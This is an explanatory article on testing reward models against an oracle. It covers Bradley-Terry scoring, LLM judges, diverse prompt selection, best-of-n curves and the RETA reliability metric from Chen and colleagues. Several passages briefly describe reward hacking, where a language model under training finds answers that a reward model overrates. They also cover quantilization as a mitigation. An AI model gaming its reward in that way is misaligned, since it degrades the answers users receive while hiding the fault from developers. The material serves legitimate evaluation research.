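# Testing open and proprietary reward models against a shared oracle at low labelling cost

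## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to test one against an oracle?

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which stands in for human judgement of the answer's quality. Developers of large language models use these scores during training, to make good answers more frequent, and after training, to pick the best of several drafts. Errors in the scores affect what users read, so developers want to know how far to trust a reward model before they use it. They usually test it by comparing its scores with the verdicts of an oracle, which is whatever source of judgement the test treats as correct. An oracle may be a crowd of website visitors or a commercial chatbot, and either can be wrong.

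### Where the scores go

The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same prompt and recording which one they choose, and fit a reward model to those choices. In the last step, the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This loop can run for thousands or millions of batches, with the reward model scoring the answers in place of a human reader.

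In best-of-n selection, the system generates n answers to a prompt, scores each with the reward model, and shows the user the highest-scoring one. The language model needs no further training, but every query uses n answers' worth of computing. In rejection sampling, a closely related method, developers use the selected answers for further training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a broad benchmark for reward models, also lists filtering training data among the uses.

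Reward no longer comes only from human preference. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two other sources: programs that check mathematics or code against a known solution, and rubrics, which split quality into explicit criteria that a language model assesses one by one. Both appear again below as oracles.

### From choices to scores

People supply choices, yet a reward model has to return a number. The bridge between the two is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If a reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the probability that a judge picks A over B is

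$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%, that the person picks A. A difference of 3 would give 95%. Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability given to each choice. In this example, that penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B, and the larger penalty leads to a larger correction to the parameters.

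Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, so a score of 2 means nothing on its own, and nobody can compare two reward models by their raw scores. The comparison has to go through an oracle. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether any true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering of answers, if pairwise choices are all that anyone can observe. This doubt doesn't affect a test that checks only orderings, but it does affect one that averages an oracle's scores, because averaging assumes that the distances between those scores mean something.

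### Trained scorers and LLM judges

The standard reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. One example in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) is Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which has eight billion parameters and was trained on about 80,000 preference pairs. Another, InternLM2-7B-Reward, was trained on more than 2.4 million pairs, some labelled by people and some produced by AI. By contrast, the preferences in HelpSteer3, a public dataset, come from professional annotators who also wrote out their reasons, according to *RightDiff* (2026).

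An LLM judge is a general language model that receives written instructions on how to judge, then the prompt and one or more answers, and writes a verdict. It needs no preference training, and changing the instructions changes the criterion, but it is slow. In an experiment in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts took 10.7 times as much judging time as a trained probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, partly because of the difference in size. The language model trained with the probe also ended with a higher rubric score than the one trained with the judge, 0.643 against 0.594. Ranking many answers widens the gap in work, since a trained scorer needs only 32 scores to rank 32 answers, while a judge that compares answers in pairs has 496 possible pairs to consider.

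### Open-source, open-weight and closed

These labels describe what the owner has released, and they apply to both scorers and judges. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an open-weight model as one whose weights, the learned parameters, anyone can download. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires more of an open-source system, which must come with all necessary code, data and parameters on approved legal terms. Similarly, the Initiative counts weights as open source only if they come with the code and the information about the data that produced them. A reward model may have public weights and public preference data but still be built on a base model whose training data are secret. "Open-weight" is therefore the safer term for most models that people call open.

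A closed, or proprietary, model is one whose owner does not release its parameters. Some are sold through an interface, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which Malik and colleagues tested as LLM judges. Others are available only inside the company that built them. Only the owner can test a model of this second kind, and can do so without revealing it if a set of answers with the oracle's labels is public.

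### Four kinds of oracle

People are the obvious choice of oracle. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. The votes came from 6,120 people, so no one person's taste dominates, and the researchers can collect a new set when the old one becomes outdated.

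An LLM judge costs less. In *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo rate each answer ten times and used the average as the oracle's score. An LLM judge makes errors too, so in their test of factual accuracy, Malik and colleagues asked two language models independently and kept a label only where both agreed.

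When an answer is plainly right or wrong, a program can check it. Frick and colleagues drew 32 answers per prompt from the same language model and, for programming tasks, ran each answer through unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code does what the task requires. This method assumes that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. It also accepts lucky guesses, such as when a model picks the right option in a multiple-choice question after nonsensical reasoning, so they discarded most prompts on which fewer than a tenth of the answers were correct.

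The last kind of oracle is a stronger reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) uses a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges to label the training data for other reward models. These labels cost almost nothing and can be produced in any quantity. However, the experiment measures agreement with the gold model, so it will not reveal a fault that both models share.

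The choice of oracle also determines what an evaluator can calculate. Pairwise votes show which answer won, but not by how much. A checking program gives a pass or a fail. An evaluator can average scores over a chosen group of answers only if the oracle scores each answer on a scale.

### Accuracy, reliability and generalisation

Accuracy is how often a reward model gives its highest score to the answer the oracle prefers. In the simplest test, the model scores two answers, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. For most of their benchmark, Malik and colleagues use one correct answer and three incorrect ones, and count a success only when the correct answer scores highest, which lowers the expected accuracy of random guessing to 25%.

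Reliability is whether the answers that a reward model scores highest are in fact good according to the oracle. The two can come apart, as three answers are enough to show. Take two imaginary reward models, X and Y:

| Answer | Oracle's score | Rank under X | Rank under Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Of the three pairs, X misorders only A and B, and Y misorders only B and C, so each has an accuracy of two in three. Yet best-of-three selection with Y picks the answer worth 9, while with X it picks the answer worth 3, which is worse than the 4.7 a random pick would bring on average. Accuracy counts swapping two bad answers as heavily as ranking a bad answer first, but the second error does more harm in selection and training because both favour whatever scores highest. Chen and colleagues suspect this is why, in their tests, accuracy over all pairs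 overrated a reward model that did poorly by most other measures.

Real reward models show a similar gap. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested 24 of them on prompts that each called for a particular style of answer. The best scores were 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% at ranking the right answer first among four. Some of that drop is expected, because the right answer must win three comparisons to rank first. If those comparisons were independent, 70% accuracy on each would give only 34%. Still, the more familiar pairwise score makes a reward model look much safer for selecting answers than it is.

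Generalisation is whether a test result also holds for new prompts, for answers from other language models, and for use in training. Zhou and Li use the word more narrowly, for the ability to rank answers correctly when users want different things, and they also check whether the ranking stays the same when the prompt is paraphrased. There is reason to expect poor generalisation, because a reward model learns from typical answers, while training and selection both favour untypical ones.

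### Why not simply train with each candidate?

In principle, a direct way to test a reward model is to train a language model with it and see whether the result is any good. Frick and colleagues call this the ultimate test but say it is prohibitively expensive. For a sense of scale, Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3, a language model with 32 billion parameters, extended their best reinforcement-learning run by 21 days on 224 processors, or roughly 113,000 processor-hours. That run used checkable rewards and aimed at a finished model, so a trial of a reward model would be far smaller. But every new reward model would need its own trial, including a search for workable settings.

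A single training run also settles little. Lambert notes that the random seed alone can meaningfully affect the final model, so a small difference between two runs may be luck. Chen and colleagues add that a result may not carry over to a language model with a different architecture. Malik and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs with 17 reward models support this. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models of similar quality, while some top scorers did badly because they descended from a different base model than the one being trained. The difference between a mediocre reward model and a good one may have no practical importance for training in that particular set-up. But it does matter in best-of-n selection, where benchmark scores did track the results, and the training runs did not reveal it.

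The remaining difficulty lies in the safeguards. Developers know that a language model under training will find answers that the reward model overrates, a failure that goes by the name of overoptimisation or reward hacking. They therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point:

$$\text{training signal} = r(x,y) - \beta \times \text{divergence from the original model}.$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Malik and colleagues mostly used 0.05. If $\beta$ is large enough, the language model stays close to ordinary answers and never produces the ones that the reward model scores wrongly. The trained model then looks fine, but its quality reflects both the reward model and the penalty. Chen and colleagues regard this as a confounding factor, and I agree if the aim is to compare reward models.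 It matters less to a developer who will always train with the same penalty.

Some training runs are still needed, because a test that avoids them is useful only if it predicts their results. Frick and colleagues trained language models with a selection of reward models to learn which of these simpler measures predicted the outcome. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026), a study of reward models for robot arms, takes a similar approach. Running reinforcement learning for every variant was impractical, so the researchers did so for only some, and compared variants on 250 recorded attempts at tasks, each of which people had given partial credit.

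## How can answers labelled once serve every later reward model?

Once people have graded a robot arm's recorded attempts, researchers can compare any number of reward models on those recordings without asking anyone to grade them again. Chen and colleagues apply the same economy to written answers. Their procedure, from April 2025, produces a labelled pool, which is a fixed set of prompts and answers that the oracle has already scored. It has six steps:

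1. The builder of the pool gathers candidate prompts and selects k of them that differ from one another.
2. A language model, the reference policy, writes N answers to each selected prompt.
3. The oracle scores every answer once.
4. The builder publishes the prompts, the answers and the oracle's scores.
5. Anyone who wants to test a reward model runs it on the same answers and records its scores.
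6. A short program compares the reward model's ranking with the oracle's scores.

The main set has 100 prompts with 256 answers each, or 25,600 answers in all. The work divides as follows:

| Task | Amount in the main set | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing candidate prompts and selecting from them | About 2,345 candidates | Builder, once |
| Writing the answers | 25,600 answers | Builder, once |
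| Scoring the answers with the oracle | 25,600 answers | Builder, once |
| Scoring the answers with a reward model | 25,600 answers per reward model | Whoever tests that model |
| Computing the result | A few seconds of arithmetic | Whoever tests that model |

A newcomer needs a computer that can run the reward model, but no annotators and no account with the company that owns the oracle.

### Choosing prompts that differ

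The candidates for the main set came from Anthropic-Helpful, a public collection of conversations in which people compared an assistant's replies. Chen and colleagues used the part set aside for testing, so that reward models trained on the rest would be evaluated on new prompts. They removed the final reply from each conversation so that the reference policy could write a new one.

Each selected prompt requires 256 labels, and paying to label a near-duplicate of another prompt adds little. A purely random choice would let near-duplicates in, so the researchers used a determinantal point process, which draws a random subset in a way that favours variety. This method needs a measure of similarity, which they got from an OpenAI embedding model. The model turns each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

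For subsets of a fixed size k, *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) gives the probability of drawing a particular subset S as

$$P(S)=\frac{\det M_S}{\sum_{|T|=k}\det M_T}.$$

Here M is a table with one row and one column per candidate, and each entry is the inner product of two arrows, which is large when they are long and point the same way. $M_S$ is the part of the table for the prompts in S, and the sum in the denominator runs over all subsets T of size k. *Diversifying Sparsity Using Variational Determinantal Point Processes* (2014) explains that the determinant of $M_S$ is the square of the volume spanned by the arrows for S. Two arrows span a parallelogram, whose area is close to zero if they nearly coincide.

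Suppose three prompts have arrows of length 1 in a plane. The arrow for prompt A, about baking bread, points at 0 degrees. The arrow for prompt B, about baking rolls, points at 10 degrees, and the one for prompt C, about contesting a parking fine, points at 90 degrees. For two such arrows separated by an angle θ, the determinant is $1-\cos^2\theta$, or $\sin^2\theta$.

| Pair | Angle | Determinant | Probability of drawing the pair |
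|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10° | 0.03 | 1.5% |
| B and C | 80° | 0.97 | 48.5% |
| A and C | 90° | 1.00 | 50.0% |

A uniform draw would choose the two baking questions a third of the time. The determinantal process does so about once in 66 draws.

There are too many ways to choose 100 prompts from more than two thousand to list them all. Chen and colleagues cite algorithms that approximate the draw, including one whose running time is proportional to the number of candidates times k. Chen and colleagues also multiply the table by a small constant, which does not change the probabilities for a fixed k because it scales every determinant by the same factor.

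The fixed size matters to a builder with a budget because k determines the labelling cost. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) chose the fixed-size version for the same practical reason, to get a small reference set for judging how confident a language model is. It used a greedy algorithm to approximate the single most diverse set instead of drawing at random. *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* (2024) does the same to choose training data, and its method can also take into account the quality of each item.

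Chen and colleagues describe their selected prompts as both diverse and representative, but these two aims conflict. Suppose nine in ten of the candidates are requests for recipes. A uniform sample of 100 would contain about 90 of them, whereas a determinantal draw would contain far fewer. Because the final score weights every selected prompt equally, it measures how well a reward model performs across a wide range of requests. A developer who wants to know how the model will perform on typical traffic would do better with a uniform sample.

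### Who writes the answers

The reference policy has to write reasonably good answers. If it produced mostly gibberish, a reward model could do well by recognising gibberish, and the test would not show whether the reward model can tell a good answer from an excellent one. Chen and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B, which was trained only to continue text, had trouble writing good answers, so they used Llama 2 7B Chat, a version trained for conversation.

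The answers also have to vary. If all 256 answers to a prompt were equally good, every reward model would choose equally well, and the prompt would not help compare the reward models. Variety also exposes the rare bad answer that a reward model overrates, since the test can catch the error only if the policy writes such an answer at least once. The researchers ran the policy at temperature 1, where it draws each word according to its own probabilities, without further favouring the most likely word.

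Using a general-purpose policy to write the answers is a compromise, and Chen and colleagues suggest that a developer who plans to train one particular language model use that model, before its training, instead. They also suggest that mixing several policies could cover a wider range of answers, but leave this for later work. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, partly did this with a pool of 2,555 prompts and four answer-writing models. Any such pool becomes dated. Llama 2, for example, dates from 2023, and a reward model that ranks its answers well may still be poor at ranking the much better answers that current models write.

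To label each answer, Chen and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the question, a reference answer and the answer to be scored. They asked for a single number from 1 to 10, based on correctness and helpfulness, with no explanation. The label is the average of ten such numbers, so it can take values in steps of 0.1. With a single whole number as the label, most of the 256 answers would have been tied.

### The best-of-n curve

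A labelled pool can show what happens when a reward model has more and more answers to choose from. Let $r$ be the reward model's score and $J$ the oracle's. The best-of-n curve plots the oracle's average score for the answer that the reward model picks from n:

$$B(n)=\mathbb{E}\left[J\left(\text{the answer with the highest } r \text{ among } n \text{ answers}\right)\right].$$

The average is taken over prompts and random draws of n answers. At n = 1, each draw contains only one answer, so every curve starts at the reference policy's average quality. The curve keeps rising for a good reward model but may rise and then fall for a flawed one, because a larger draw is more likely to include an answer that the model badly overrates. The RETA metric uses the same labels but averages over a top fraction of the answers, whereas the best-of-n curve uses only one from each draw.

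The number n is a poor measure of how hard the selection pushes, since going from one answer to two changes far more than going from 100 to 101. Researchers usually convert it to a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers depart from what the reference policy would normally write. For each selected answer, take the logarithm of how much likelier selection has made it, then average over selected answers. The usual formula is

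$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

It follows from a short calculation. Let u be the share of the policy's possible answers that the reward model scores below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n has a value below u only if all n answers do, which happens with probability $u^n$, so its probability density is $nu^{n-1}$. Selection has made an answer at position u likelier by exactly this factor, and the average logarithm is

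$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The result does not depend on the reward model. Two reward models that score answers quite differently give the same distance from the reference policy at the same n, so an evaluator can plot both on one axis. Measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, the distance is 0.19 at n = 2, 1.84 at n = 16 and 4.55 at n = 256.

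These distances are small compared with those reached in training. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reinforcement learning in settings such as summarisation typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and best-of-n would need n of about 60,000 to go as far. A pool with 256 answers per prompt reaches less than half that distance. Labelling 60,000 answers to each of 100 prompts would cost about $47,000 at the price Chen and colleagues paid per answer. Even the larger pool would not fully reproduce the effect of training, since OpenAI warns that a nat of best-of-n and a nat of reinforcement learning are not equivalent.

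The formula holds only if the policy almost never writes the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that in general it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, of which the reward model prefers one. Selection can at most double the probability of the preferred output, however large n is, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. At n = 256 the formula gives 4.55. They also showed that the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. The formula is usually accurate enough for replies of several paragraphs, because δ is tiny, but it can be badly wrong for one-word answers.

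### One set of answers for every n

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) developed a version of GPT-3 that answered questions with the help of a web browser. To estimate the curve at n, they drew N answers per question, once, and considered every possible subset of size n. The more obvious method, for n = 16, is to draw 16 answers, look up the oracle's score for the one the reward model scores highest, and repeat many times with new answers. This wastes most of the answers, and the work starts again for n = 17.

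With four answers and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The answer that the reward model ranks first wins all three of its pairs, the second wins two, the third wins one and the fourth wins none. The weights are therefore 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0, and the estimate is the sum of the oracle's scores, each multiplied by its answer's weight.

The general rule comes from the same count. For the answer at rank j, with rank 1 the highest, to be the best of a subset, the other n − 1 members must all come from the N − j answers below it. Dividing the number of such subsets by the number of all subsets gives

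$$w_j=\frac{\binom{N-j}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}},\qquad \hat B(n)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_jJ_j,$$

where $J_j$ is the oracle's score for the answer at rank j. For N = 256 and n = 16 there are about $10^{25}$ subsets, but the formula needs only one sort and 256 weights. An evaluator computes it for each prompt and averages the results.

Suppose the oracle has scored four answers 9, 6, 4 and 3. A hypothetical reward model, P, ranks the answer scored 6 first, then those scored 9, 4 and 3. Another, Q, ranks them in the oracle's order.

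| n | Weights, from first rank to last | Estimate for P | Estimate for Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6, 0 | 6.67 | 7.17 |
| 3 | 3/4, 1/4, 0, 0 | 6.75 | 8.25 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 6.00 | 9.00 |

Four labels were enough to draw two complete curves. P's curve rises and then dips, which is how overoptimisation looks on such a plot. A third reward model would put the same four scores in another order, so its curve would need no new oracle labels.

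The estimator is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero over many pools. Any subset of n answers is a fair draw from the reference policy, so its winner's score is right on average, and so is the mean of many such scores. But the subsets overlap heavily, and $10^{25}$ of them carry no more information than the 256 answers they come from. At n = N only one subset remains, so the estimate for each prompt rests on one label. The estimate is therefore noisiest at the right-hand end of a best-of-n curve, where a decline would show.

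In WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on separate data, as the oracle instead of human labellers. Its estimates predicted human preferences well up to n = 64, but the researchers expected them to be too high at much larger n, because selection would eventually pick out answers that both reward models overrate.

Chen and colleagues say that labelling every answer first and reusing the labels has since become standard practice for best-of-n curves. They cite Gao and colleagues' experiments with a gold-standard reward model as another example. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses the estimator, applying it to 8,192 answers per prompt, enough to reach 8 nats. The paper plots curves for small reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, all with the same evaluation prompts.

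### What the labels cost

Chen and colleagues report that labelling the main set cost $199.3, or 0.78 cents for each of 25,600 answers. The cost per reward model is about $20 if ten models share the pool and about $2 if a hundred do.

| Set and oracle | Answers | Total | Per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main set, GPT-4 Turbo | 25,600 | $199.3 | 0.78 cents |
| Main set, Claude 3 Sonnet (estimate) | 25,600 | $61.4 | 0.24 cents |
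| Main set, GPT-3.5 Turbo (estimate) | 25,600 | $10.0 | 0.04 cents |
| Multi-turn set, GPT-4 Turbo | 5,120 | $64.0 | 1.25 cents |

These are 2024 prices for models that newer ones have since overtaken, so they show the scale of the expense but not what the labelling would cost today. The two cheaper estimates also don't account for whether the weaker oracles' labels would have been as good.

The multi-turn set tests longer conversations. It uses 20 of the 80 two-question exercises in MT-bench, a public test for chatbots, again with 256 answers to each. Each oracle query contained two full conversations, one of them a reference, so the price per answer was higher.

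Nearly all the money went on the oracle's input. GPT-4 Turbo cost one thousandth of a cent per input token (a word or part of a word), so 0.78 cents paid for about 780 tokens of instructions, question, reference and answer. The ten scores added little, because each was a single token and OpenAI's interface could return all ten for one query. Ten separate queries would have multiplied the bill almost tenfold. Embedding the candidate prompts cost even less, at about 24 cents for all 2,345 even if each had been 780 tokens long.

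The published figures leave out the computing needed to write the answers and to run each reward model on them. Running a small trained scorer on the tester's own hardware is a modest expense. Testing an LLM judge behind a paid interface involves no labelling cost, but the tester must pay for its scores. Chen and colleagues estimate that having Claude 3 Sonnet score the main set would have cost $61.4, and the charge is the same whether Claude serves as the oracle or as the candidate.

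Labelling a whole pool is also poor value for someone who has one reward model and only wants to know how good its choices are at best-of-256. The oracle then needs to score only the 100 answers the model selects, which costs 78 cents. Scoring the quarter of answers that the model ranks highest would take 6,400 labels and cost about $50. Doing this for four reward models whose top quarters don't overlap would cost as much as labelling the whole pool. The advantage of labelling everything grows with the number of models and the number of values of n that an evaluator wants to examine. A shared pool also keeps the oracle fixed, while a company can change or withdraw a commercial model between tests.

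### Owners of closed models

The owner of a closed reward model can download a public pool, run the model on its own machines and publish one number. It doesn't have to release the parameters or the 25,600 individual scores, or send anything to the company behind the oracle. The owner may have good reason to keep the scores private, since a competitor could use them to train an imitation. Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at the online retailer Shopee, tested their own models in much this way. They had trained five of the ten models in their study.

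Outsiders, however, have to trust the number. They cannot tell whether the owner used the whole pool, computed the metric correctly or reported the best of twenty versions. Releasing the individual scores would let them recompute the metric but would not prove that the reward model produced those scores. The oracle's labels are public, so anyone could copy them, add a little noise and submit a nearly perfect ranking. Training the reward model on those labels would have a similar effect and be harder to detect.

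Anyone can check an open-weight model's scores by running it again. Ai2 released *RewardBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark for reward models, with public code and data, so a sceptic can reproduce an open model's entry on its leaderboard. A closed model that returns scores through a paid interface can be checked in much the same way, as long as its owner does not change it in the meantime. If outsiders have no access to the model, an independent auditor would have to run it at the company or watch someone else do so.

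An organiser could keep the labels secret by publishing only the prompts and answers, collecting each owner's scores and computing the result centrally. This is a limited safeguard when the oracle is a commercial chatbot, because a dishonest owner can buy nearly the same labels from the same supplier. For the main set, that would have cost about $200.

### Whether the pool is still available

Chen and colleagues state that they released their code and benchmark, but they give no address for either. As of December 2026, searches for the paper's title and the names of the two sets find no public repository. Unless the researchers supply the files on request, others cannot currently use this pool to avoid labelling costs when testing reward models.

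Someone could rebuild the labelled pool from the paper, which contains the instructions to the oracle, the selection method and the formulas. But the prompts and answers are random draws, so a second pool would differ from the first even with the same oracle. Anyone who wanted a fair comparison with the published results would also have to run the older reward models on the new pool. Five of the ten older models came from public sources.

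## How does RETA measure reliability, and is it steadier than looking at the single best answer?

A best-of-n curve follows only the answer that a reward model ranks first. Chen and colleagues thought one answer per prompt was too little to judge a reward model on, so they proposed averaging over a larger group, such as the quarter of answers with the highest scores. They named the measure RETA, short for "reliable at eta", where eta (η) is the fraction of answers in the group.

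### The ratio

RETA for one prompt is the oracle's average score for the reward model's top-ranked fraction η of answers, divided by the oracle's average score for all the answers. For example, a reward model ranks eight answers, and the oracle's scores for them, from first rank to last, are 8, 6, 7, 5, 6, 4, 5 and 3. At η = 1/4, the top fraction is the first two answers, which average 7. All eight average 5.5, so RETA is 7/5.5, or 1.27. Random ranking would give 1 on average, and ranking the answers in the oracle's order would give 7.5/5.5, or 1.36.

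For a set of prompts Q, the metric is the average of these ratios:

$$\mathrm{RETA}(\eta)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{T_q(\eta)}{M_q}.$$

Here $T_q(\eta)$ is the oracle's average score for the top fraction η of answers to prompt q, and $M_q$ is its average score for all of them. The order of answers within the top group doesn't affect RETA, so if the reward model had swapped its first two answers, RETA at 1/4 would still be 1.27.

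The numerator is also the expected quality of an answer picked at random from the reward model's top fraction, a selection rule that AI safety researchers call quantilization. Jessica Taylor proposed the rule as a milder alternative to maximising an imperfect objective, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015). Its main property, given in Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019), is that selecting from the top fraction η makes no option more than 1/η times as likely as it was before. At η = 1/4, a rare and terrible answer that the reward model overrates becomes at most four times as common.

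RETA and best-of-n can be compared by how strongly each one selects. Picking from the top fraction η of answers moves the selected answers log(1/η) nats from the reference policy, or 1.39 nats at η = 1/4. Best-of-10 moves them 1.40 nats by the usual formula, so the two select about equally strongly. Matching best-of-256 would take an η of about 1/95.

### What the ratio converges to

Chen and colleagues define RETA as the limit of this ratio when the number of answers per prompt grows without end, and they prove that the limit exists. Let $r(a)$ be the reward model's score for answer a and $J(a)$ the oracle's. Let $\Theta(\eta)$ be the threshold that only a fraction η of the reference policy's answers reach. For a single prompt, the theorem gives

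$$\mathrm{RETA}(\eta)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[J(a)\mid r(a)\ge\Theta(\eta)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[J(a)\right]}.$$

The proof starts from a sample of n answers. The policy draws all of them in the same way, so each has the same chance of landing in the top ηn, and the expected average for the top group is

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[J(a)\cdot\mathbf{1}\{r(a)\ge\text{the }\eta n\text{-th highest score in the sample}\}\right],$$

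where the symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. As n grows, the ηn-th highest score in the sample settles on $\Theta(\eta)$. A few answers near the threshold may still fall on either side of it, but they cannot move the average much because the oracle's scores are bounded. Exactly a fraction η of answers lie above the threshold, so dividing by η turns the expression into an average over those answers alone.

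The theorem excludes any η at which the threshold jumps, such as η = 1/4 for a reward model that scores a quarter of the answers above 5 and the rest below 2. Ties cause a different problem, which the theorem's conditions do not cover. If an LLM judge gives 10% of answers a 10 and 40% a 9, its top quarter should contain all the 10s and some of the 9s, but the formula averages over every answer that scored 9 or more, which is half of them. Trained scorers rarely produce ties, so this hardly affects the ten models that Chen and colleagues tested. Applying RETA to an LLM judge requires a rule for ties, such as giving every tied answer the same average weight.

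### Estimating it from 256 answers

Each prompt has a limited pool of N answers. Chen and colleagues draw a random sample of n answers from the pool, compute the average for its top fraction η, and repeat this 200 times. They do this for every n from $3N^{2/3}$ to $5N^{2/3}$ (about 121 to 202 when N = 256) and average all the results. When ηn is not a whole number, the answers next to the cut-off get part of the weight. With η = 1/4 and n = 121, ηn is 30.25, so the top 30 answers count in full and the remaining 0.25 goes to a blend of the 30th and 31st.

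The range of n is a compromise between bias and variance. With n = 4, the top quarter is the best of four answers. In $0.75^4$, or 32%, of draws, all four fall outside the policy's true top quarter, so the average includes an answer that does not belong. This bias shrinks as n grows. But at n = N there is only one full sample, and the result depends on which answers land just inside the cut-off. Chen and colleagues found that their estimates occasionally became unstable above n = 250.

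Smaller samples soften the cut-off. If each draw contains different answers, nobody needs to simulate the 200 samples, because counting subsets gives the exact weight of the answer at rank j, as it does for best-of-n:

$$w_j=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{\binom{j-1}{i}\binom{N-j}{n-1-i}}{\binom{N}{n}},\qquad m=\eta n.$$

The sum covers the cases where the sample contains fewer than m higher-ranked answers. With m = 1, the formula reduces to the best-of-n weights. For N = 256, n = 128 and η = 1/4, the weight falls gradually from nearly full at rank 50 to almost nothing at rank 78, instead of dropping to zero after rank 64. This gradual decline makes the estimate less sensitive to small changes in the ranking, but it doesn't reduce the random variation in which 256 answers the policy generates.

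The exponent 2/3 comes from research on a different quantity. Cheung and Lee (2005), in *Variance Estimation for Sample Quantiles Using the m Out of n Bootstrap*, studied estimating the variance of a sample quantile, which here corresponds to the threshold, not the quality of the answers above it. In their simulations with 200 observations, an automatic procedure chose resamples that averaged between 8 and 35 observations, far fewer than 121. Banerjee and Chakrabarty (2025), in *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion*, report that Cheung and Lee's variance formula is incorrect. So the theory gives little support to this range, and Chen and colleagues say they chose the multipliers 3 and 5 empirically. The choice probably matters little, because their estimates level off quickly as n increases.

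### The first choice and the second

The main argument for RETA is that measures based on one answer per prompt are unstable. Chen and colleagues drew the usual best-of-n curves for their ten reward models, then drew them again using the answer each model ranked second instead of first. A good measure should change little under this swap, but the two sets of curves differed considerably.

They found the same with two ranking measures from web search. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), as they use it, gives 1 if the reward model's first choice is also the oracle's favourite, 0.63 if the oracle ranks it second, and less with each place below. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The researchers ranked the ten reward models by the quality of their first choices and again by that of their second choices:

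| Reward model | NDCG, first choice | NDCG, second choice | MRR, first choice | MRR, second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-headed model, which averages five scores from one network | 7th | 2nd | 9th | 2nd |
| Ensemble, which combines three separate models | 2nd | 6th | 2nd | 6th |

Most of the other models moved only one or two places. Across all ten, the rank correlation between the two NDCG orderings is 0.67, where 1 means identical orderings.

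Some of this instability comes from NDCG and MRR themselves. The oracle's second-ranked answers get an NDCG of 0.797, rather than the 0.63 expected without ties, which implies that its top two answers tie on about 45 of the 100 prompts. MRR nevertheless halves a model's credit for choosing the second-ranked answer instead of the first. The best-of-n curves are better evidence because they average the oracle's scores, which avoids this problem.

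Even so, the comparison does not separate noise from a real difference. A reward model may overrate one kind of bad answer so much that it always ranks such an answer first but ranks the others well. Its first and second choices would then differ in a pool of any size, and averaging them would hide the fault. A more direct test would have the policy write a second set of answers to the same prompts and check which measure ranks the reward models in the same order both times. Chen and colleagues did not report such a test.

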